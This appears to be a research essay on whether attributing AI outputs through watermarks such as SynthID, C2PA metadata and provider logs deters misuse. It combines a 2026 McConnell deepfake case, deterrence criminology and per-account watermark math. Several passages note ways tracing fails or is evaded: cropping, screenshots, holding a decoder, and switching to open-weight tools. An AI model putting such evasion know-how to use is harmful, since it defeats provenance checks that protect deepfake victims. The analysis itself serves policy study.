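# Does Making AI Outputs Attributable Deter Misuse?

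## Background: attribution, misuse and deterrence

Attribution means linking AI output, such as an image, a recording or a passage of text, to its source. AI companies do this with watermarks hidden in the content, signed records attached to files, and the logs they keep on their customers. Some governments now require part of this marking. One hope is that these measures will deter misuse, because someone who expects a fake to be traced to them may decide not to make it. Whether that hope is reasonable depends a good deal on what "source" means, as a fake photograph from July 2026 illustrates.

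### The McConnell image

US Senator Mitch McConnell was hospitalized on June 14, 2026, and the public saw little of him afterwards. In early July, an image spread on Reddit and X that appeared to show him in a hospital bed, in distress and covered in tubes. The fact-checking site Snopes called it a fake. eWeek's *Google SynthID Helped Expose a Viral McConnell Deepfake* (2026), which drew on the Snopes check and TechCrunch's reporting, says that on July 8 Snopes found a SynthID watermark in the image, an invisible mark that Google introduced in 2023. The Next Web's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake* reports that the watermark survived repeated screenshots and reposts across platforms.

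Google developed the SynthID watermark, but OpenAI has put it into its own images since May 2026, so finding the watermark does not mean that a Google tool made the picture. In *FAKE Photo Of Mitch McConnell On Life Support Was Generated Using OpenAI*, Payne (2026) ran the image through OpenAI's checking tool and got a match, which established that OpenAI's tools had produced it. Payne also traced the claim to a July 7 post by an account on X, but whoever runs that account may have made the image or found it somewhere else.

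Payne does not say who made the content, and the watermark could not have been used to identify them. OpenAI states on its help page about these marks that a positive result "does not identify who created the content", and that the marks contain no details about the user, the user's organisation or the prompt.

### Four levels of attribution

"Traceable" can therefore mean any of four things:

1. **AI:** some AI system made or altered the content.
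2. **Service:** a particular company's tool did.
3. **Account:** a particular customer account asked for it.
4. **Person:** a particular human being was using that account.

SynthID showed that AI had made the McConnell image, and Payne's check traced it to the service, but identifying an account takes more information. *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant* (Pfefferkorn, 2025) describes the first known US federal search warrant asking OpenAI for user data. The administrator of several dark-web sites that hosted child sexual abuse material told an undercover agent that he or she used ChatGPT, and shared specific prompts and parts of the replies. Investigators gave OpenAI that text and asked who had typed the prompts. The text was distinctive enough to identify an account without a watermark.

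The warrant also asked for names, addresses and payment data, because an account does not by itself show who used it. People share accounts, steal them and open them under false names. OpenAI's policy on government requests (OpenAI, 2026) allows for compromised accounts, where the customer on file may have had nothing to do with the request under investigation. Identifying only the account in such a case risks false attribution, that is, naming an account whose holder did not make the content.

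One example of attribution to a person is a lawsuit from the same month as the McConnell image. According to Reuters' *Musk's xAI sues Grok user over sexualized 'deepfakes'* (2026), Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued a South Carolina man, alleging that he misused its Grok system to create child sexual abuse material. Police had arrested him in February, five months before the suit, on charges of sexually exploiting minors, so the suit did not reveal who he was. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2026) mentions an FBI warrant to xAI for a suspect's Grok prompts, but there too the agents already knew who the suspect was and could say whose account they wanted. A traceability scheme is meant to identify the person who made a file found in circulation, which is much harder than finding a known suspect's account.

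A person can be sanctioned personally only if the output is attributed to them. Courts cannot sentence an unidentified ChatGPT user, and schools cannot expel one. A company can close an account without knowing who holds it, which is a real penalty, but a small one for somebody who can open another the same afternoon. A mark that shows only that an output was made by AI, or with a particular company's tool, gives a would-be offender no personal sanction to fear unless some further step connects the output to a name.

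### Watermarks, signed metadata and provider logs

A watermark is a signal hidden in the content itself, such as in an image's pixels or a text's choice of words, that a matching detector can read. OpenAI adds a watermark called textGrain to ChatGPT's text in the European Union. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next word or word piece. The watermarking system prepares several altered versions of those probabilities, which on average equal the originals. A secret key selects one version, and the model draws its next word from that version at random. Anyone who holds the key can later test whether a passage follows the key's pattern more often than chance would allow. This test is statistical and sometimes wrong. At a false alarm rate of 1%, OpenAI detected 69.0% of marked texts in Spanish, the best language, and 42.2% in Romanian, the worst. It could improve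 detection in the weaker languages by strengthening the signal. Detectors also miss marked images. In a small test by eWeek, Google's Gemini missed an image from ChatGPT, while OpenAI's checker missed images from Gemini and a screenshot of a ChatGPT image whose original it had recognised. The McConnell watermark did survive screenshots, and these trials are too few to show how often a watermark will.

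Signed metadata is a record attached to a file that describes how the file was made. The common standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, and its records are called Content Credentials. A record can list which tool created or edited the file, when, and which organisation vouches for the information. A cryptographic signature makes tampering evident, because changing any entry invalidates the signature. The record holds far more detail than a watermark, and camera makers and news organisations use the same standard for real photographs. However, the record is not part of the image itself, so a screenshot or file conversion loses it. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) gives this as the reason for using both, since the metadata carries the context and the watermark remains when the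 metadata is gone. OpenAI signs the metadata on its images as a company, and the signature does not identify the customer.

Provider logs are the records a company keeps about its accounts and what they did. OpenAI's *EU privacy policy* lists names, contact details, dates of birth, payment information and transaction history, as well as the content users supply. These records can lead to a person, but outsiders cannot look them up themselves. In the United States, OpenAI asks for a subpoena, court order or similar process before it releases account details, and for a warrant or its equivalent before it releases prompts and outputs. The request must also contain enough information to identify the account unambiguously. An investigator who has only an image with a service-level watermark knows which company to ask but may be unable to specify the account. A user-level watermark would identify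 the account because it carries a different code for each one. OpenAI preserves data for 90 days on request, and for 90 more if asked again, but without a request the records may already be gone when an investigator seeks them.

Governments are using this route more often. Pfefferkorn reports that they sent OpenAI 71 requests for user data in the second half of 2024. The categories in OpenAI's *Government requests for user data* add up to 309 requests for the second half of 2025, and the figures in OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* add up to 794 for January to June 2026, about eleven times the number eighteen months earlier. The 2026 total is about one request per million users, based on Pfefferkorn's figure of 800 million ChatGPT users in 2025, and the requests cover all kinds of investigations, not only those into AI fakes.

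Far more cases start inside the company. In the same six months of 2026, OpenAI sent 126,597 reports to the CyberTipline, the US clearing house for suspected child sexual exploitation. A provider that finds such material on its own service can see the associated account, so it doesn't need a watermark in the file. For this offence, then, watermarks may contribute little to the traceability that offenders have most reason to worry about.

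### What deterrence means

Deterrence is the prevention of offences through fear of a sanction. Criminologists divide it by whose behaviour changes, and how. General deterrence applies to people who have not been sanctioned but hold back because they fear they might be. For example, a student might drop the idea of making a fake nude of a classmate after hearing that such images can be traced to accounts. Specific deterrence applies to people who have already been sanctioned and offend less because of it. Restrictive deterrence is a partial effect, in which people still offend, but less or more cautiously. A student might make one image instead of twenty, or keep it off the school's group chat. Victims would benefit from this change, but counting offenders would not reveal it.

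Three properties of a sanction could matter to someone considering an offence: its certainty, severity and speed. Certainty is the probability that the offence leads to a sanction. It is lower than the certainty of apprehension, the probability of being caught, because some people whom the police catch are never penalized. Severity is how bad the sanction is for the person who receives it, and speed is how soon it follows the offence. Family, peers, schools and employers can also impose informal sanctions, which may matter more to a teenager than legal ones.

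The simplest model of the decision puts these together. A person offends if

$$b > p \cdot s$$

where $b$ is what the person expects to gain, $p$ is perceived certainty (the chance of a sanction as the offender sees it), and $s$ is how bad the sanction would be, marked down if it lies far in the future. Real people do not calculate like this, least of all when angry or drunk, but the inequality makes it clear where attribution could act. Better tracing leaves $b$ and $s$ roughly where they were. It works through $p$, which research on ordinary crime suggests is the more promising place to push. And $p$ is a belief. A watermark that nobody has heard of can raise the true chance of punishment while deterring no one, and a rumour of tracing can deter people with no watermark behind it.

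### Benefits that are not deterrence

Marking can do good in three other ways, and evidence for them is easy to mistake for evidence of deterrence.

A watermark can tell viewers that an image is AI-generated even if they don't know who made it, as happened with the McConnell image. It is less help when the image is authentic. When a photograph of McConnell in a rehabilitation facility with his wife came out on July 12, X users declared it AI-generated or years old. McCullough (2026), in *Social media users spread conspiracy theories about Mitch McConnell after photo release*, reports that several forensics experts examined the photograph and found no evidence of AI. The lack of a watermark could not have settled the argument, because plenty of AI tools leave none.

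Platforms that scan uploads for watermarks can also label or delete a fake within minutes, regardless of who made it. Quick removal may help the victim of a sexual deepfake more than a prosecution two years later.

Attribution can also help catch offenders after the fact. The dark-web administrator in Pfefferkorn's account was, according to the government, a frequent ChatGPT user who described his prompts to a stranger. OpenAI's logs evidently did not frighten him, but they may have helped the investigation, which led to a suspect's arrest. A conviction could prevent further crimes by keeping the offender in prison. These benefits count as deterrence only if this offender or others change their behaviour out of fear. They could still justify a law that requires marking, even if it deterred no one.

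### Four groups of misusers

The inequality above will come out differently for different people, so any estimate has to keep at least four groups apart.

Impulsive users of mainstream tools work with whatever is already on their phone. PetaPixel's *xAI Sues Man for Using Grok to Create CSAM Deepfakes* (2026) describes an avalanche of pornographic deepfakes, mostly of women, after xAI gave Grok the ability to edit images. Typically, the user makes a single request to undress the woman in a photograph, often from an account in their own name. This takes seconds and little or no planning.

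People committed to making sexual deepfakes do so repeatedly. According to Engadget's *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes*, xAI's complaint alleges that the defendant uploaded ordinary pictures of numerous adults and minors to two accounts between December 8, 2025 and February 18, 2026, and asked Grok to sexualise them. If the allegation is true, the defendant kept this up for ten weeks. Someone that motivated also has reason to learn which tools keep records.

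Organised fraudsters work for money and treat the risk of getting caught as part of doing business. A crew might clone a finance director's voice and phone a clerk to demand an urgent transfer. Such groups commonly use stolen identities, so the name on an account may belong to another victim.

State-backed operators work for a government or with its protection. One might use a model to write hundreds of comments posing as local voters before a foreign election. Investigators may identify the office and even the individual responsible, but be unable to arrest anyone.

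The estimate starts with what deterrence research supports, what the marks and laws make traceable, and how likely a misuser is to be identified and punished. It then accounts for what offenders believe about that risk and how they adapt to it, for instance by moving to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without an account. The results of earlier traceability schemes serve as a check on this reasoning, and the last step is a separate calculation for each of the four groups.

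## What deterrence research shows about certainty and severity

### Becker's model

The inequality $b > p \cdot s$ is a simplified version of a model by the economist Gary Becker. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, treated crime as an ordinary economic choice. People offend when they expect to get more out of it than they would from spending the same time and effort on something else. The expected value of an offence is

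$$EU = p\,U(Y - f) + (1 - p)\,U(Y)$$

where $Y$ is what the offence brings in (money and satisfaction together), $f$ is the punishment converted into money, $p$ is the probability of conviction, and $U$ is how much the person values each outcome.

For a risk-neutral person, who cares only about averages, this reduces to $Y - pf$, and certainty and severity become interchangeable. Suppose a fake is worth $600 to its maker, the chance of punishment is 1%, and the punishment would be as bad as losing $50,000. The expected cost is $500, so the person goes ahead. Doubling either the chance to 2% or the punishment to $100,000 raises the expected cost to $1,000 and stops the offence. Since police and courts cost money, Becker concluded that with risk-neutral offenders the cheapest policy would be to catch very few of them and punish those very harshly. The model therefore does not imply the common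 belief that certainty matters more than severity.

It can still be true of real people. Becker showed that a small rise in $p$ deters more than an equal percentage rise in $f$ when

$$\frac{U(Y) - U(Y - f)}{f} > U'(Y - f)$$

The left side is the average harm per unit of punishment, and the right side is the harm from the last unit. If the last unit hurts less than the average unit, raising the chance of punishment deters more than raising its severity by the same proportion. Suppose five years in prison feels like a loss of 30 to someone, and ten years like a loss of 40, because the later years add less. At a 10% chance of conviction, the five-year sentence has an expected loss of 3. Doubling the sentence raises that to 4, while doubling the chance raises it to 6.

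Becker described offenders as risk preferrers if certainty of punishment deters them more than severity. Mungan and Klick (2014), in *Forfeiture of Illegal Gains, Attempts, and Implied Risk Preferences*, dispute that inference. Offenders who are caught often lose their proceeds as well as being punished. A higher chance of capture makes both losses more likely, whereas a longer sentence increases only the penalty. Certainty can therefore deter even a risk-neutral offender more than severity does. Whether certainty or severity matters more still depends on what offenders are like, which is an empirical question.

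### Certainty of apprehension

The best-known reading of the data comes from Daniel Nagin, a professor of public policy and statistics at Carnegie Mellon University. Nagin, in *Deterrence*, accepts the old view that certainty deters more than severity, but narrows it to the certainty of apprehension. The chance of a sanction is a product of several probabilities:

$$P(\text{sanction}) = P(\text{caught}) \times P(\text{prosecuted} \mid \text{caught}) \times P(\text{convicted} \mid \text{prosecuted}) \times P(\text{sanctioned} \mid \text{convicted})$$

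If these probabilities are 20%, 50%, 80% and 50%, the chance of a sanction is 4%. Catching 40% of offenders would double it to 8%, and so would sanctioning every convicted offender. In the simple model, the two reforms deter equally. Nagin sees no reason to expect this in practice, and almost all the evidence for certainty concerns the first step, getting caught. *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a summary of Nagin's work by the US Justice Department's research institute, NIJ, adds that there is no evidence that making conviction or imprisonment more likely strengthens deterrence. Nagin more carefully writes that the policing and survey research does not address laws that make prison mandatory after an arrest. Researchers have mostly not tested the later steps, so the lack of evidence does not show that making them more likely has no effect.

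Informal sanctions are one reason the first step might count for more. An arrest can cost someone a job, a marriage or the good opinion of their friends before any court has ruled. Nagin borrows the term "fear of arrest" for this from the criminologists Kirk Williams and Richard Hawkins. If $p_a$ is the chance of getting caught, $c$ the informal cost of getting caught, $q$ the chance of a legal sanction after that, and $s$ its severity, then

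$$\text{expected cost} = p_a\,(c + q\,s)$$

With $p_a$ at 2%, $c$ at $20,000, $q$ at 10% and $s$ at $50,000, the expected cost is $500. Doubling the legal penalty, $s$, raises it only to $600, because the penalty accounts for just $100 of the original $500. Doubling the chance of getting caught, $p_a$, raises it to $1,000. This difference doesn't depend on assuming that the person likes risk.

This advantage shrinks as $c$ gets smaller. A student whose parents and school would find out has a large $c$. Someone in a fraud crew, whose friends all do the same work, may have almost none. A higher chance of detection then deters that person only through the prosecution that follows.

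### Longer sentences

Nagin relies on five studies of the threat of prison. *The Miracle of the Cells* (Weisburd, Einat and Kowalski, 2008), a randomised trial in New Jersey, found the largest effect. It studied probationers who had fallen seriously behind on court-ordered fines and restitution. One group had ordinary probation, another had intensive supervision, community service and the threat of a return to court and jail, and a third had only the threat. Both threatened groups were significantly more likely to pay than the ordinary group, and their results were similar, so the supervision and community service seem to have added little.

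Nagin takes this as evidence that certainty deters, since people who didn't pay were likely to be jailed, but also that certainty works only if something unpleasant follows. Enforcement was unusually easy in this case because the court knew each person's name and address and could see whether the money had arrived. Nobody had to work out who had committed the violation, which is the hard part of enforcing rules against AI fakes.

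California's three-strikes law is a test of severity, because a third conviction for a serious or violent felony could bring 25 years to life. According to Nagin, the economists Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok compared people with two such convictions to people tried for a second strike but convicted of a lesser offence. The groups were alike in age, race and time served, but only the first faced the third-strike sentence, and it had about 20% fewer arrests afterwards. The much harsher sentence did have an effect, but Helland and Tabarrok calculated that the cost of the extra imprisonment probably far exceeded the benefit.

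Two studies of harsher penalties found little or no deterrent effect. In Project Exile, federal prosecutors in Richmond, Virginia, took over gun cases against people with felony records, who then faced much longer sentences than under state law. Steven Raphael and Jens Ludwig compared adult with juvenile homicide arrests in Richmond, and compared the city's gun homicides with those of cities that had followed similar trends before the program. They found no apparent deterrent effect. David Lee and Justin McCrary tested whether offending in Florida dropped suddenly when people turned 18 and their cases moved to the harsher adult courts. They estimated a tiny drop that was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

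Randi Hjalmarsson's study of the same birthday gives less reason to expect that changing people's beliefs will deter them. In a national survey of young American men, the perceived chance of going to jail for car theft rose by 5.2 percentage points when they reached the age of adult prosecution. Yet Hjalmarsson found no convincing evidence that they committed less crime. One explanation, which fits Nagin's view, is that the birthday changed what happens after an arrest but not the chance of arrest. Another is that a five-point increase is too small to affect behavior.

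Severe penalties may also make offenders work harder to avoid identification. Marvell and Moody (2001), in *Lethal effects of three strikes*, compared US states over time and found that three-strikes laws were associated with 10–12% more homicides in the short run and 23–29% more in the long run. They attribute the increase to a few criminals who, facing decades in prison, killed victims and witnesses who could have identified them. The percentages deserve caution because homicide rates changed for many reasons across states that decade, and the motive is an inference. A milder form of the same logic applies to AI, because a harsher penalty for a traced fake gives its maker more reason to use a tool that leaves no trace.

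Some older research gives elasticities, the percentage change in crime for each 1% change in a policy. Durlauf and Nagin (2009), in *The Deterrent Effect of Imprisonment*, report estimates for the imprisonment rate from about zero to −0.4. One reviewer, John Donohue, thought −0.15 to −0.20 the most plausible. At −0.2, a 10% rise in the imprisonment rate goes with 2% less crime. These figures can't be used to estimate deterrence, because they combine crimes that people chose not to commit with crimes that they couldn't commit because they were in prison. Crime rates also affect how many people go to prison, and most of the studies did not account for that.

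In *The impacts of incarceration on crime*, Roodman (2017) reviewed about three dozen of the more rigorous studies, obtained or reconstructed the data for eight, and found significant methodological problems in seven. Like Nagin, he concluded that tougher sentences hardly deter crime, but he also concluded that even the best studies in the field are less reliable than they look. His review was about incarceration, so he did not check the policing studies in the same way, and they provide most of the evidence that certainty deters crime.

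### Police numbers and hot spots

In September 1944, German soldiers occupying Denmark arrested the entire Danish police force. Street crimes such as robbery rose sharply, while fraud changed much less. Nagin counts this kind of evidence among the most convincing, because the police disappeared for a reason unrelated to the crime rate. The difference also shows that visible policing matters more for robbery, where offenders have to look out for police, than for crimes like forgery that can be committed at a desk.

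Later studies of sudden changes in policing found similar results. Jonathan Klick and Alexander Tabarrok studied crime in Washington, D.C., where the terrorism alert level went from "elevated" to "high" and back four times between March 2002 and July 2003. Police presence around the National Mall reportedly rose by about half during high alerts, and crime there fell by a statistically significant amount. In Cincinnati, officers made fewer arrests for minor offences after a police shooting and riots in 2001, and crime increased substantially.

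In Minneapolis, 3% of addresses and intersections produced half of all calls to the police. Lawrence Sherman and David Weisburd randomly assigned some of these hot spots about twice the usual patrols, and total crime calls fell by 6% to 13%. Since patrols rose by about 100%, the elasticity of crime calls with respect to patrols was roughly −0.06 to −0.13. Anthony Braga later reviewed nine evaluations of hot-spot policing, and seven found significant reductions in crime. He found no evidence that crime simply moved to nearby streets, and in some cases those streets improved too.

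These results are the strongest support for the claim that certainty deters, but they concern a kind of certainty that traceability mostly doesn't provide. Nagin distinguishes between police acting as sentinels, whose visible presence discourages a would-be offender, and police acting as apprehension agents, who find the offender afterwards. He thinks that most of the deterrence comes from sentinels, and that there is limited strong evidence that later apprehension deters crime. In the studies he cites, faster responses to emergency calls did not lead to more arrests, largely because people called long after the offender had left. Better investigation probably does not raise the risk of arrest much either.

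A watermark is more like detective work than a police patrol. It does nothing visible while someone is making a fake, and helps only when somebody finds the file and tries to trace it. One could argue that the older studies of detectives found no effect because their success rate was low, and that tracing would make them far more successful. DNA databases are a closer test of that argument than patrols are. The fall in crime at patrolled street corners is not a sound basis for estimating the effect of a hidden code in an image.

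### How people form beliefs about getting caught

Deterrence depends on how likely people think they are to be caught. The longest record of those perceptions comes from Dunedin, New Zealand, where researchers have followed about 1,000 people born in 1972–73. In *Using risk of crime detection to study change in mechanisms*, Barnes, Moffitt and colleagues analysed answers from 985 of them at ages 18, 21, 26 and 38. Interviewers asked, for example, how many times they would get caught if they shoplifted on ten different days. The average answer rose from a little over five at 18 to a little over six at 38. Averaged over shoplifting, car theft, burglary and fraud, the perceived chance of being caught rose by only about four percentage points in those twenty years.

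People who thought one crime risky tended to think the others risky too. At 18, the correlations between perceived risks for the four crimes ranged from 0.25 to 0.54, and a single underlying factor fitted the answers best. Domestic violence, which the interviewers added later, was an exception. People who expected their family to think less of them also gave higher chances of getting caught, as if they were judging how bad getting caught would be instead of how likely it was. On this evidence, people's beliefs about the risk of being traced may come largely from a general outlook that was in place by 18, before they had heard of watermarks.

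That outlook seems to matter for behaviour. An earlier analysis of the same cohort found that people who perceived a higher risk at 18 committed less crime at 26, even after adjusting for self-control and social class. This is a correlation, and cautious people may differ from others in ways the researchers did not measure.

The perceived risk of punishment is only weakly connected to the actual risk. Kleck, Sever and colleagues (2005), in *Missing Link in General Deterrence Research*, telephoned 1,500 residents of 54 large urban US counties, asked about punishment for homicide, robbery, assault and burglary, and compared the answers with official records. Of 20 estimates of the effect of actual punishment on perceived punishment, two were significantly positive, one was significantly negative, and 17 did not differ significantly from zero. *Reassessing the missing link in general deterrence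 research* (2022) dropped the assumption that people can name accurate percentages and compared only rankings, such as the order of crimes by risk. Perceived and actual rankings did not match either. According to *Gary Kleck*, a Crime and Justice Research Alliance profile of the lead researcher, residents of counties with a large police presence perceived a slightly lower risk of arrest.

Nagin and others reply that these comparisons reveal little about deterrence, a dispute covered in *The Policy‐to‐Perceptions Link in Deterrence*. The official figure is usually the share of known crimes that end in arrest, so it leaves out opportunities that people passed up because, for example, a police car was parked outside. Most residents have also never considered a robbery and have no reason to know the odds of arrest. Both points are fair, but they don't show that potential offenders know the odds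 any better. Lochner (2003), in *Individual Perceptions of the Criminal Justice System*, studied young American men, a group that commits a good deal of crime, and found that their beliefs about the chance of arrest rose with local arrest rates but were largely idiosyncratic.

Direct information can change people's beliefs about their risk of being caught or punished. In an experiment, Pickett (2016) gave people information about arrest risk that conflicted with their own estimates. They revised those estimates, which in turn changed their stated willingness to commit white-collar crime, though stated willingness is weak evidence of conduct. Barnes and colleagues also describe a Dutch field experiment in which police stopped moped riders more often, and the riders' perceived risk of punishment changed. In both cases the information reached people individually, which a clause in the terms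 of service rarely does.

### Learning from getting away with it

Experience has more effect on how people judge the risk of arrest. Lochner found that young men who offended without being arrested lowered their estimate of the risk, while those who were arrested raised it. They also lowered it when a brother or sister committed crimes, but did not seem to raise it when the sibling was arrested. *Direct and indirect experiential effects in an updating model* found something similar among serious young offenders, whose perceived risk fell most when relatives committed crimes and escaped arrest. The belief that people can offend without being caught therefore spreads through families, and there is no obvious reason it could not also spread through a group chat.

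Anwar and Loughran (2011), in *Testing a Bayesian Learning Theory of Deterrence Among Serious Juvenile Offenders*, found that being arrested raised offenders' perceived chance of getting caught by 6.3% compared with committing the same crime and escaping arrest. Experienced offenders reacted less, as the theory predicts, because one more experience changes little for someone who has already had many.

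Suppose a person initially believes that making a fake carries a 50% chance of arrest, and holds that belief as firmly as if they had seen ten earlier offences, five of them ending in arrest. After five fakes with no consequences, their estimate falls to 5/15, or 33%. After ten, it is 5/20, or 25%. An arrest for the eleventh raises it only to 6/21, or 29%. If a tracing scheme actually catches 1% of fakes, most people who try making them will make dozens without consequences and lower their estimate of the risk.

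*Recency and decay effects in sanction risk updating* (2026) used two long-running studies of American youth and found that recent arrests had a fairly large effect on the perceived risk of sanctions, while older arrests had a small and statistically insignificant effect. As time passed after an arrest, people drifted back towards their earlier beliefs about the risk.

The level of perceived risk may matter as well as the change in it. In *Re-Examining the Functional Form of the Certainty Effect in Deterrence Theory*, Loughran, Pogarsky and colleagues (2012) estimated the shape of the relationship between perceived risk and offending from data instead of assuming a straight line. Among serious young offenders, perceived risk deterred only once it passed a threshold between 30% and 40%, and the effect grew much stronger near the top of the scale. In the calculation above, the person's perceived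 risk falls below that threshold after a handful of fakes.

If the threshold holds for other people, raising perceived risk from 1% to 10% would deter no one, while raising it from 35% to 45% might deter a good many. That is far from certain, because the sample consisted of serious offenders, who may be harder to deter than a teenager with no criminal record and a university place to lose. *Perceptual saturation in deterrence* (Altikriti, Anderson and Petrich, 2024) examines an earlier step, the nonlinear relationship between arrest rates and people's perceptions of both risk and reward. Saturation at that step would mean that each extra arrest changes people's perceptions less than the one before. A forecast of how well tracing deters misuse would then have to account for how enforcement affects belief and how belief affects behaviour, and it could be badly wrong if it assumed that either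 relationship was linear.

### Evidence against the certainty principle

Probation should be the ideal setting for certain punishment. In the early 2000s Steven Alm, a judge in Hawaii, started Project HOPE, which sent probationers to jail immediately but briefly when they broke the rules. Their identities were already known, and violations were likely to be detected. Early results excited policymakers, but a 2016 experiment at four sites had negative results. In *Revisiting the effectiveness of HOPE/swift-certain-fair supervision programs*, Pattavina, Long and colleagues (2024) combined 24 evaluations of such programmes from 18 studies. The average effect on reoffending was −0.058, which they describe as statistically significant but substantively small, and they found weak or no effects across different versions of the programme.

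Defenders of certainty can point out that this evidence concerns specific deterrence, among people whom the courts have already punished, many of them drug users. The contrast with the fine-payment trial suggests another explanation. Both programmes threatened known people with likely jail time, but someone with money can pay a fine after a single calm decision, whereas staying off drugs means resisting the same temptation every day. A near-certain sanction may work well when compliance takes one decision and poorly when it takes daily restraint.

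Surveys also find modest effects. *Perceptual Deterrence* (Tyler, 2024) cites a study in which differences in perceived risk explained about 5% of the variation in drug use. Some of that weakness may come from measurement error, because noise in people's guesses about risk hides real relationships. When Lochner modelled this error, the estimated deterrent effect was strong.

Tyler, a social psychologist at Yale, accepts that threats deter but thinks they use a lot of resources for small gains. He argues that people obey mainly because they see the law and those who enforce it as legitimate, and that they judge legitimacy by whether the authorities listen, explain themselves and treat people fairly. Threats can even weaken this motive by leading people to weigh the penalty instead of feeling a duty to obey. But the two approaches can be combined. Tyler describes an experiment in which police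 trained in fair treatment heavily patrolled high-crime areas, and crime fell while the legitimacy of the police rose.

Much of the evidence that legitimacy makes people obey the law comes from surveys in which law-abiding people also say they respect it, so it is hard to tell whether the respect or the obedience came first. The theory also applies only to people who could feel an obligation to obey. A teenager may stop making fake nudes after learning that they are a serious wrong, with or without a watermark, but the same lesson would probably not stop a professional fraudster, who already knows that fraud is wrong.

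Mears and Stafford (2026), in *Deterrence*, object to asking whether certainty or severity matters more. Every punishment has some level of both, so a study of longer sentences measures their effect only at the chance of getting caught in that setting. Severity might matter a great deal where that chance is high. They conclude that criminologists know little about when legal sanctions deter at all. This is more pessimistic than Nagin's view, but it is a useful warning against applying an elasticity estimated in one setting to another.

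### What traceability would need

Tracing can deter misuse only if it leads to consequences the person wants to avoid. Even when an output is traced to a named person, a school, an employer or a prosecutor must be willing to act on that information.

The person also has to know about the risk before making the fake. *A systematic review of tagging as a method to reduce theft* finds that shop tags can deter thieves who notice them, while concealed tags may only help staff catch them. An on-screen notice telling users that the image will carry a code for their account would make a watermark more like a tag that thieves notice. The effect of publicity tends to fade without enforcement. Tyler describes how a publicised crackdown on drunk driving reduced the offence until drivers realised that the real risk was still low.

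Finally, the person has to weigh the risk when deciding whether to act. According to Tyler, deterrence works for crimes with an economic motive, such as burglary, but not for expressive crimes or those committed in the heat of the moment. Tracing would therefore seem more likely to deter fraudsters than angry ex-partners. But a fraudster who weighs the risk carefully will also compare tools, and may pick one that keeps no records.

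## How a mark can lead to an account

The watermark in the McConnell image could be traced only to OpenAI, because it contained no information about the customer. A provider could instead give every account its own watermark. *Watermark-based Attribution of AI-Generated Content* (Jiang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes how to do this and measures how often it would identify the right account.

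### A code for every account

Each account's code is a string of 64 bits (zeros and ones). The scheme has five steps:

1. **Registration.** When a customer opens an account, the provider assigns it a code and stores the code in a database.
2. **Generation.** Whenever the account makes an image, an encoder hides the code in it.
3. **Decoding.** When someone brings a suspicious file to the provider, a decoder reads 64 bits from it. It returns 64 bits for any image, even a holiday photograph with no watermark.
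4. **Comparison.** The provider counts how many of those bits agree with each code in the database.
5. **Naming.** If the closest code agrees in at least 58 of the 64 places, the provider attributes the file to that account. Otherwise it treats the file as not its own.

The scheme tolerates six wrong bits because compression and other ordinary handling can cause the decoder to misread some of them. That tolerance is dangerous if two accounts have similar codes. When Jiang and colleagues drew 100,000 codes at random, the closest two differed in only eight of their 64 bits. If the decoder misread six of those eight, the result would be six bits from the right code but only two from the wrong one, and the provider would name the wrong customer.

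They therefore choose each new code to be as unlike the existing ones as possible. Finding the best code takes too much computation to be practical, but an approximate search took about 24 milliseconds per account, and the closest codes it produced differed in 17 bits. A code read with six wrong bits is still at least 11 bits away from every other account's code, so any marked file that passes the threshold is matched to the right account.

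### Experimental results

Jiang and colleagues simulated a service with 100,000 users, using images from DALL-E 2, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion. They put each user's code into 100 images and tried to trace them. The scheme traced more than 94% of images correctly even for the user with the worst results, and fewer than 0.1% of users had a rate below 98%. With DALL-E 2 and Midjourney images, 85% of users had every image traced correctly. Average accuracy stayed close to 100% in a test with a million users.

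Tracing also survived moderate compression, blurring, noise and changes in brightness. It failed much more often once JPEG quality fell below 40 on a 100-point scale, but compression that heavy also degraded the picture. Someone with a copy of the decoder could defeat tracing without visibly damaging the picture, so providers have good reason to keep decoders private.

These results are impressive, but the images were only 128 pixels square, and the handling tests did not include cropping or screenshots, which images on social media usually go through. Constantin (2026), in *Google opens SynthID Detector to all to spot AI images, video, audio*, cites a Reuters finding that Meta's checking tool missed cropped fakes made with Meta's own image model.

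### The chance of naming the wrong account

Suppose someone submits a file that has no watermark, such as a real photograph. The decoder still returns 64 bits, and in the simplest case they are random. Each has an even chance of agreeing with a given account's code, so the probability that at least 58 agree is

$$q = \frac{1}{2^{64}} \sum_{k=58}^{64} \binom{64}{k} \approx 4.5 \times 10^{-12}$$

or about 4.5 in a trillion. But the provider compares the file with every code it has issued. With $N$ accounts, the chance that at least one of them matches is

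$$1 - (1 - q)^N \approx Nq$$

With 100 million accounts, the chance that an unmarked file matches at least one of them is about 4.5 in 10,000. If people submit a million unmarked files, about 450 will be falsely attributed to someone. The experiments found almost no false matches, but they were too small to reveal this problem. With 1,000 unmarked images and 100,000 accounts, the expected number of false matches was about 0.0005.

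The provider can require closer agreement, but it will then miss more marked files. The table shows this tradeoff for 100 million accounts, assuming that the decoder's errors are independent. Jiang and colleagues assume an error rate of 1% per bit when they project their results to a service of this size. The 5% rate represents a file in worse condition.

| Bits that must agree | False matches per million unmarked files | Marked files missed, 1% of bits wrong | Marked files missed, 5% of bits wrong |
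|---|---|---|---|
| 58 | 450 | 0.0004% | 4% |
| 60 | 4 | 0.05% | 22% |
| 62 | 0.01 | 2.7% | 63% |

Raising the threshold from 58 to 60 bits removes over 99% of the false matches. The provider loses almost no true matches when the file is in good condition, but more than a fifth of them when it is damaged. The provider could reasonably use two thresholds, a loose one for generating leads and a strict one for closing an account or naming its holder to the police.

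Longer codes would make coincidences rarer, but they are harder to read back. With one of the study's three watermarking methods, the share of bits read correctly for the 1% of users with the least accurate readings fell from 97% with 48-bit codes to 90% with 64-bit codes and 84% with 80-bit codes.

How much to trust a match depends on what share of the submitted files carry a mark. Suppose people submit a million files and the service uses the 58-bit threshold. If one file in ten carries a mark, there will be about 100,000 true matches and 400 false ones, so 0.4% of the matches will point to the wrong account. If only one in a thousand does, there will be about 1,000 true matches and 450 false ones, so nearly a third will be wrong. A police unit that already has good reason to think a particular service made an image is closer to the first case, while a website where anyone can upload anything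 may be closer to the second.

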